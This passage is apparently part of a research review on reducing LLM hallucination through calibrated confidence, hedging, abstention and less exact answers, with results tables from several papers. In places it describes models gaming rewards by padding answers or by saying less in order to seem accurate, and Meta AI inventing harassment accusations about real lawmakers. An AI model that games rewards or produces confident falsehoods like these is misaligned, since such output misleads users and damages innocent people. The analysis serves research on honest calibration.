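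### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also build the same penalties into the training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with a fixed penalty λ learns to answer when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which limits it to one balance between errors and unanswered questions. The paper's method trains one model to meet different confidence targets, and it largely preserved the model's general abilities.

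*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence p with each answer. Software can then hide any answer whose p is below the threshold that a user chooses. Averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds turns it into a reward for the stated confidence:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong.

If a model states confidence p in an answer whose real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, if an answer has a 25% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an expected reward of −0.36, while stating 25% gives about 0.06.

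Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with this reward. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 38.3 to 4.9 percentage points. Its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of its errors were strongly overconfident, which the paper defines as a stated confidence above 70%. After training, only 3.9% were. (The paper describes sorting errors both by stated confidence and with a judging model, so these two percentages are less certain than the calibration result.)

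These figures imply that strongly overconfident errors fell from about 58% of all answers to 2.5%. But the model was still wrong 64% of the time, so someone who saw its answers without the confidence scores would be hardly better off. Hiding every answer with confidence below 70% would remove nearly all the errors, but the averages don't show how many right answers it would also hide.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain probably came from formatting, because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose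 from 58.9% to 99.9%.

A marker can make the software search for information before the model finishes its answer. Guo and colleagues combined the marker with a detector that uses the model's internal states to determine when to search. This system would have triggered a search for 88% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 15% of the original model's.

A model can also abstain too much. *CalibraRL* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. It found many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, but also "I don't know" responses to questions that the model could answer correctly on other attempts. It therefore bases the reward for abstaining on how well the model does on its other attempts at the same question.

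### Hedges that match internal confidence

People seldom state percentages in conversation, so researchers also try to make a model's hedges informative. They usually aim for wording that matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. For example, "probably" would suit an answer that the model gives on most attempts but not all. Developers can measure this consistency without knowing the correct answer.

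*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias) argues that fixed training examples are a poor way to teach a model to express uncertainty. An example that expresses doubt about a fact the model knows teaches it false doubt, and what the model knows changes during training. The paper also warns that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare.

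*MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts instead of training. It improved the match between a model's hedges and its internal confidence by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its responses to those from a simpler prompt 83% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models in two stages. In the first, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence from how consistent its other responses are. The reward is higher when the score is close to this estimate. The model also predicts how well its scores match, and training gives extra weight, the "metacognitive feedback", to good responses where this prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

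The table shows how closely stated confidence matched internal confidence across ten sets of questions, where 1 is a perfect match. The training rows show results before the second stage, which changed the match by at most 0.02.

| Model and method | Match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| with MetaFaith's prompts | 0.67 | 28% |
| with standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
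| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| with MetaFaith's prompts | 0.63 | 51% |
| with standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 with MetaFaith's prompts | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with MetaFaith's prompts | 0.70 | 78% |

After this training, two small models expressed their confidence more faithfully than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both small models lost some accuracy here when given MetaFaith's prompts, although the MetaFaith paper reports no loss of performance.

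The trained Llama model was still wrong on 59% of questions. This kind of training mostly teaches a model to label doubtful claims rather than remove them. It also doesn't help the model flag a mistake it makes consistently. If a model always gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, an answer that faithfully reflects the model's confidence will state the error without hedging.

### Doubt about one part of an answer

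Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. If a model writes "probably 10 March 1879", the hedge is appropriate, but the reader can't tell from it whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

A confidence score has the same problem. Suppose one model is certain of the month and year but gives the day a 25% chance of being right. Another is certain of the day and month but gives the year a 25% chance. Both are 25% confident in the full date, and both could be perfectly calibrated. A reader who needs only the year can rely on the first model but not the second, and can't tell from the score or the word "probably" which model they have.

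Liu and colleagues assign one score to each sentence, which may contain several details. In "She probably lost her committee seats after the ethics investigation", the hedge seems to apply to the loss of her seats, and a reader may assume the investigation happened even if the model invented both. This matters for false stories about real people, which often mention the institutional detail in a subordinate phrase.

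Yona and colleagues suggest attaching warnings to individual details, such as a specific date in a long answer. They also argue that one confidence score is not enough, because uncertainty can come from a gap in the model's knowledge or from an ambiguous question, and these call for different wording. They propose this as a direction for research and don't test it.

### Rewards for accuracy in long answers

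In a long answer, a model can leave out only the claims it is unsure of instead of abstaining entirely. Developers can encourage this by penalizing unsupported claims, but the model may then leave out useful information too.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) compared five rewards for training two small models on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with source documents. The strictest reward gave 1 point if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. Another added small bonuses for the number of supported sentences and for beating an earlier answer in a comparison. The other three used a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover. Two AI models wrote checklists for each question, and a third merged them.

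The table shows the share of answers with no unsupported claims, the average checklist score, and the average number of factual claims per answer.

| Reward | Qwen3 4B: fully supported | Checklist | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported | Checklist | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
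| Support, detail and comparison | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 50% | 22% | 8.9 |
| Support and checklist | 26% | 48% | 23.0 | 50% | 46% | 17.3 |
| Support, checklist and comparison | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |

With the strict reward, both models gave far more answers that were fully supported, but they made fewer claims and covered less of what the questions asked for. The DeepSeek model made less than half as many claims, and its checklist score fell by more than half.

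Much of the improvement may come from saying less, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error. If each of the DeepSeek model's claims had the same independent chance of being supported, cutting their number from 19.4 to 8.6 would alone raise the share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 50%, almost exactly the observed result. By the same calculation, shorter answers would account for a little over half of Qwen's rise. This estimate is rough because real claims aren't independent, but it is a reason not to take the higher scores as evidence that the models became much more accurate about each claim.

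A bonus for detail can reward padding, because a model earns it for any supported sentence, however trivial. With this bonus, Qwen made more claims than before training but covered slightly less of the checklist. Rewarding checklist coverage alone had the opposite problem to the strict reward, as both models made about twice as many claims as before training and the share of fully supported answers fell.

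Wang and colleagues prefer the combination of support, checklist and comparison because it also improved both models' results on creative writing and on a separate checklist test. For invented detail, the DeepSeek result for support and checklist alone is more encouraging, because the share of fully supported answers more than doubled while the number of claims fell by only about a tenth.

None of the rewards helped much on the closed-book version of FActScore, in which models write about named subjects without any documents. Of the tests, this one is most like a chatbot describing a person from memory. The share of fully supported answers stayed near zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to what the models know about those subjects, since this training doesn't change that knowledge.

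### Knowledge and awareness of its limits

Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by encoding more facts, rather than by getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They think this detection is hard because a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones too weakly. In the studies they reviewed, that separation usually scored 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

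Their simulated model had a score of 0.71 and had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors to 5%. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or higher, well above any they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

The SimpleQA results for leading models partly fit this argument. Without the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but it declined to answer only about 3% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 8% for Grok 4, about 14% for GPT-5 and about 52% for Claude Opus 4.5.

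OpenAI's smaller models are a counterexample. In the same study, Kalai and colleagues compared the older o4-mini to GPT-5-mini, with and without an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
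| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When they had to guess, the two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the large drop in errors came from GPT-5-mini declining to answer more often, not from greater knowledge. It also declined selectively, which removed about 73% of the wrong answers it would have given by always guessing and 27% of the right ones.

This doesn't refute the argument about separation. Losing 27% of right answers is a real drawback, and more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini still gave were wrong. The older model may also have been able to detect its likely errors equally well, but not been trained to act on this.

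For somewhat later models, the website Live in the Future gives secondhand results from AA-Omniscience, a test that uses different questions from SimpleQA. When it failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 86% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models aren't the newest as of late 2026. The wide differences in how often they decline probably reflect developers' choices as well as technical limits.

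Kalai and colleagues rely on abstention to prevent hallucinations. Yona and colleagues would instead count only confident errors as hallucinations and let models give doubtful answers with a suitable hedge. Hedging seems reasonable for a date in a history question, but less so for an accusation, because a chatbot that says a lawmaker "may have" harassed someone can still damage an innocent person's reputation.

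### Questions with a missing subject

Detecting an incomplete question doesn't require a model to track the limits of its memory. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in full and again with the subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with little difference between models. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. Some incomplete questions still contained enough clues for a good guess, so answering wasn't always a mistake. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely and used the lowest reasoning settings, which may have discouraged them from asking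 for clarification.

Across both versions of the questions, the models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was some sign of error. But the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% and 22.3%, not a significant difference). They answered 471 incomplete questions, but named the subject they were assuming, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of those answers.

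## Can models give less exact answers when they know less?

A model that is fairly sure of the year but not the day can give only the year, instead of guessing a full date or declining to answer. People often do the same when they are unsure.

### Questions with several right answers

Most factual tests accept only one level of exactness, so they can't give credit for a correct but less exact answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a test that accepts several levels. Each of its 12,452 questions has a list of right answers, ordered from most to least exact. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the right answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is correct if it matches any of those listed, and a separate score gives more credit for more exact answers.

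A language model wrote the coarser answers from short descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers checked 358 answers by hand and found no factual errors. A few were uninformative, such as "a music label" in response to a question about which music label represents a singer.

When asked in December 2023 when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born, ChatGPT gave answers that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so every answer had the right year but the wrong date.

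Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), uses this pattern. The model answers the same question several times. A language model then reads the answers and returns the most specific statement consistent with all of them, which for Bils would be "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "I don't know". Taking more samples, or sampling with more randomness, tends to make the final answer less specific because the samples disagree more.

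Yona and colleagues compared DRAG with prompts that told the model to say when it didn't know. On the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. With a prompt, the model declined to answer up to 20% of the questions and gave a correct but coarser answer to about 5%. With DRAG, it declined about 7% and gave a correct but coarser answer to about 20%. These figures imply that the share of exact, correct answers was similar under both approaches, at a little under 40%, so DRAG's coarser answers mostly replaced abstentions.

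Without DRAG, the models nearly always gave exact answers, so accepting coarser ones raised their measured accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The gain was close to 20 points with DRAG.

Accuracy on exact answers fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure, but accuracy leveled off when less exact answers also counted. This suggests that models know something about obscure subjects, just less exactly. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing, though, since coarse answers are easier to guess. In the paper's example, a model can guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

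### Training on what the answers share

DRAG needs many answers to every question, which makes it slow and expensive. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give the coarser answer directly. Their main questions were about when and where 1,640 famous people were born and died. For each model, the method works like this:

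1. The model answers the same question 20 times.
2. Software works out what each answer implies. For example, "14 March 1879" also implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
3. The software finds the most exact value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. It rewrites suitable answers so that they give this value and nothing more exact. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value reaches 16, the new answer is "I don't know".
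5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers, meaning that they train it further on these examples.

If 18 of the model's 20 answers put Albert Einstein's birth in 1879 but disagree on the day and month, the model learns to answer "1879". It learns how exact to be from how consistent its own answers are, without using the true date.

Ellinger and Groh also added a small set of examples on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For each one, they chose the most exact correct answer that the model rated above 20 wrong ones.

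The training seems to work because of the shared values. When the researchers fine-tuned their smallest model on its own single answers, rewritten but no less exact, it did slightly worse than before.

### The value of a correct year

Accuracy alone would favor very vague answers, since a model that always named the right millennium would score 100%. Ellinger and Groh therefore use a utility score that gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and between 0 and 1 for a correct one, depending on how much it narrows down the date:

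value = log(1,000 ÷ years left open) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ (1/365)).

The formula assumes that the date could initially fall anywhere within 1,000 years. An exact day leaves a range of 1/365 of a year and is worth 1. A year leaves a range of one year and is worth log 1,000 ÷ log 365,000, or about 0.54. The year is worth more than half because it cuts the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, while going from the year to the day cuts them by a factor of only 365.

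If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × value − (1 − p).

The table applies this to a model with invented levels of confidence.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Value if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 30% | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Month and year | 60% | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Year | 95% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Decade | 99% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

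The year is the best answer here. The decade is safer but leaves out too much information. An exact day is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, while a year needs about 65% and a century about 85%, because a less exact answer scores lower when it is right.

In the bridge example, where the model is 90% sure of the year, the expected score is about 0.39 for giving only the year and almost −1 for giving a full date.

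The score penalizes every error equally, whether a birth date is off by a day or by a century. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty ignores the size of the error.

### Results for four models

The table shows how the models answered date questions before and after fine-tuning. The shares of wrong and missing answers are inferred from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
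|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 0% → 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |

Correct but less exact answers count as "right", so the models didn't necessarily learn any new dates. The three smaller models also abstained much more often, which accounts for some of the drop in errors.

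Ellinger and Groh compared fine-tuning with three other methods: a prompt telling the model to give a broader answer when it was unsure of the details, DRAG with 20 samples, and a fixed cap that cuts every answer down to one level of detail, such as the year. For the cap, they chose the level that scored best on the test itself, an advantage a real system wouldn't have. The table gives the average utility.

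| Model and question | No change | Prompt | DRAG | Best cap | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
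| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Limiting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than a third of its answers had the right year but counted as wrong when given in full. Fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than this limit but twice the utility, because the limit also removes days and months that the model knows. For example, the fine-tuned Ministral still correctly gave Judy Garland's full birth date, 10 June 1922.

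For LFM, the smallest model, the best cap on date precision was the century, and fine-tuning did no better than that cap. For places, DRAG did better than fine-tuning on both Ministral and Qwen, though the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant.

Gemma, the largest model, benefited least from fine-tuning. Its dates improved, but simply limiting dates to the year worked significantly better. For places, fine-tuning made no significant difference, and the prompt worked best. Larger models may follow such a prompt better, but one large model is too few to tell.

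The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, fine-tuning would lower all four models' scores on places and Qwen's score on dates. Someone who doesn't mind wrong answers would have less reason to use fine-tuning.

### Abstentions that became errors

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of questions not included in training, about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 20% to 53% for Qwen and from 25% to 36% for Gemma. But about 19% of Qwen's answers, though correct, were no more informative than "was written by an author".

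Gemma originally declined to answer about half of these questions. After fine-tuning, it declined fewer than 3%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers compared each new response with the original, ranking a correct answer above declining and declining above a wrong answer. The original response ranked higher in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of those Gemma had gone from declining to answering incorrectly.

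The training examples may explain this. Gemma's answers about the famous people in the training set usually matched one another, so only 105 of its 4,339 examples about them were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. With so few examples of abstaining, Gemma may have learned to answer almost everything. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 16 matching answers may also have made it more likely to answer even when its answers disagreed, but they did not retrain the models with a stricter requirement.

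There is still evidence that the models learned something more useful than answering every question vaguely. On three sets of new questions, all four models made their answers less exact more often when the original model had been less confident. This link was weaker for questions about common misconceptions once the researchers accounted for the length and exactness of the original answers.

### Coarsening a long answer

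A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a model's confidence can vary between them. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes Selective Abstraction, a method that handles each claim separately. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims, and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less exact versions. For example, 3 March 1920 might become March 1920, then 1920, then the 1920s, then the twentieth century.

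The model rates these versions too. The software keeps the most exact version rated above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then writes a new text from the remaining claims.

To measure the results, Goren and colleagues use risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims for which a fact-checking program found no support in Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. They estimate the information in a claim from how many things of the same kind it fits:

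information = 1 − log(number that fit) ÷ log(number of that kind).

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information in the claim.

A higher threshold lowers both risk and coverage. The researchers plotted risk against coverage and used the area under the curve as a score, where lower is better. They tested five models on biographies and on questions about other subjects. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction lowered the score by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

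Selective Abstraction had a smaller advantage over a simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once instead of writing a series of versions. Its score was 7% lower than the simpler method's for biographies and 8% lower for the other questions. Most of the benefit may therefore come from just allowing a vaguer version.

DRAG did worse on long answers. Goren and colleagues adapted it to merge five whole answers. At the same coverage, its risk was 16 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's for biographies and 26 points higher for the other questions. Prompting the model to answer at a suitable level of exactness led to a risk 12 points higher than Selective Abstraction's for biographies and 10 points higher for the other questions.

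The revised answers can still contain many errors. In a small test on ten biographies, 81% of the claims by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had no support. At a threshold of 80, Selective Abstraction reduced that share to 64% and kept 76% of the information. It also increased the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds.

The method depends on the model's confidence ratings. In tests on biographies, gpt-oss-120b rated a correct claim higher than an incorrect one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method will therefore often make true claims less specific and leave false ones unchanged.

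The method can make a correct detail less exact while leaving a false one in place. In a biography of the film director George Cukor, the smaller gpt-oss-20b originally listed *The Diary of Anne Frank* (1959) among his films. At a threshold of 75, the revised version stated that he directed it "in the 1950s". The film did come out in 1959, but George Stevens directed it.

At a threshold of 98, risk had fallen from 70% to 17%, but the biography had lost the credit, along with 82% of its information. One of the remaining sentences was "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

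### Keeping, coarsening or dropping claims

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a similar method but compare each claim with the available evidence instead of relying on the model's own confidence. In their example, a draft gives the place and year of an agreement. The evidence supports only the place, Geneva, so the method keeps it and removes the year.

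For every claim, the system writes one coarser version and scores how well the evidence supports each version. It keeps the exact claim if its score passes one threshold, uses the coarser version if that version's score passes another, and otherwise drops the claim. The researchers set both thresholds using separate prompts. They considered only settings where they could be fairly confident that less than 10% of the remaining claims would lack support, and chose the one with the highest utility. To calculate utility, they gave 1 point for a supported exact claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser one, 0 for a dropped claim, and −1 for an unsupported claim.

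The test covered 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. The last row of the table shows the upper limit for this approach, using a perfect selector given full information about which versions have support.

| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
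| Coarsen, with preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen, with adjusted thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Perfect selector | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Adjusting the thresholds mattered because the preset ones were too strict and made many supported claims less specific. Huang and colleagues found the same on smaller sets of answers, including some by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But coarsening added little. The published figures imply that the method with adjusted thresholds coarsened only about 260 claims and dropped 620. It left almost exactly as many claims unchanged as the method that only deletes. Most of the improvement over the unedited answers therefore came from removing claims.

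About 900 of the original claims lacked support, and only about 250 of them had a coarser version that was supported. Even the perfect selector had to drop the other 72%, because their coarser versions lacked support too. A system that tried several coarser versions might find support for more of them, and the share could differ for other models. In these answers, though, too much detail was the problem in only a minority of unsupported claims.

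Huang and colleagues also warn that coarsening could make a weak system look trustworthy just because its answers are vague. They recommend reporting how much exact information a method keeps as well as how many of its claims have support.

### Coarsening a false accusation

Meta AI's false stories about New York lawmakers are hard for these methods to handle. Suppose a reply says that a lawmaker was accused of sexual harassment and "removed from two committees in 2019". This wording is invented, but City & State reported that Meta AI produced false stories of this kind. Coarsening could change the punishment to "removed from committees", then to "faced consequences". Each version is at least as likely to be true as the one before, but all of them still imply an accusation, so they are all false if nobody accused the lawmaker.

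The utility score handles this correctly if the model's confidence is accurate. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone made the accusation, even the most informative version of the story has an expected score of at most 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the model should abstain.

Repeated answers may not reveal how unlikely the accusation is. The state attorney general's office got "similar results" when it repeated the reporters' test, according to City & State (2024). Suppose 20 replies about one lawmaker all described an accusation but named different committees and years. DRAG would remove the committees and years and keep the accusation. Training on the shared content, as Ellinger and Groh do with dates, would teach the model to repeat the accusation.

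This happened in their study with a harmless fact. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893. The original model gave a full date, 29 January 1898. The fine-tuned model gave only the year, which was still wrong.

Making an answer less exact can also remove the details that would let a reader catch a false story. If the Meta AI reply with the impossible resignation year had used only the words "later resigned", the mistake would have been harder to notice.

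A system could check the accusation before deciding how much detail to keep. Meta AI did better when reporters asked directly about an accusation, so asking about it separately might stop some false stories. But checking isn't reliable in general. Goren and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, an existing method that checks an answer after the model has written it. At the same coverage, Chain-of-Verification's risk was 16 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's for biographies and 21 points higher for the other questions.
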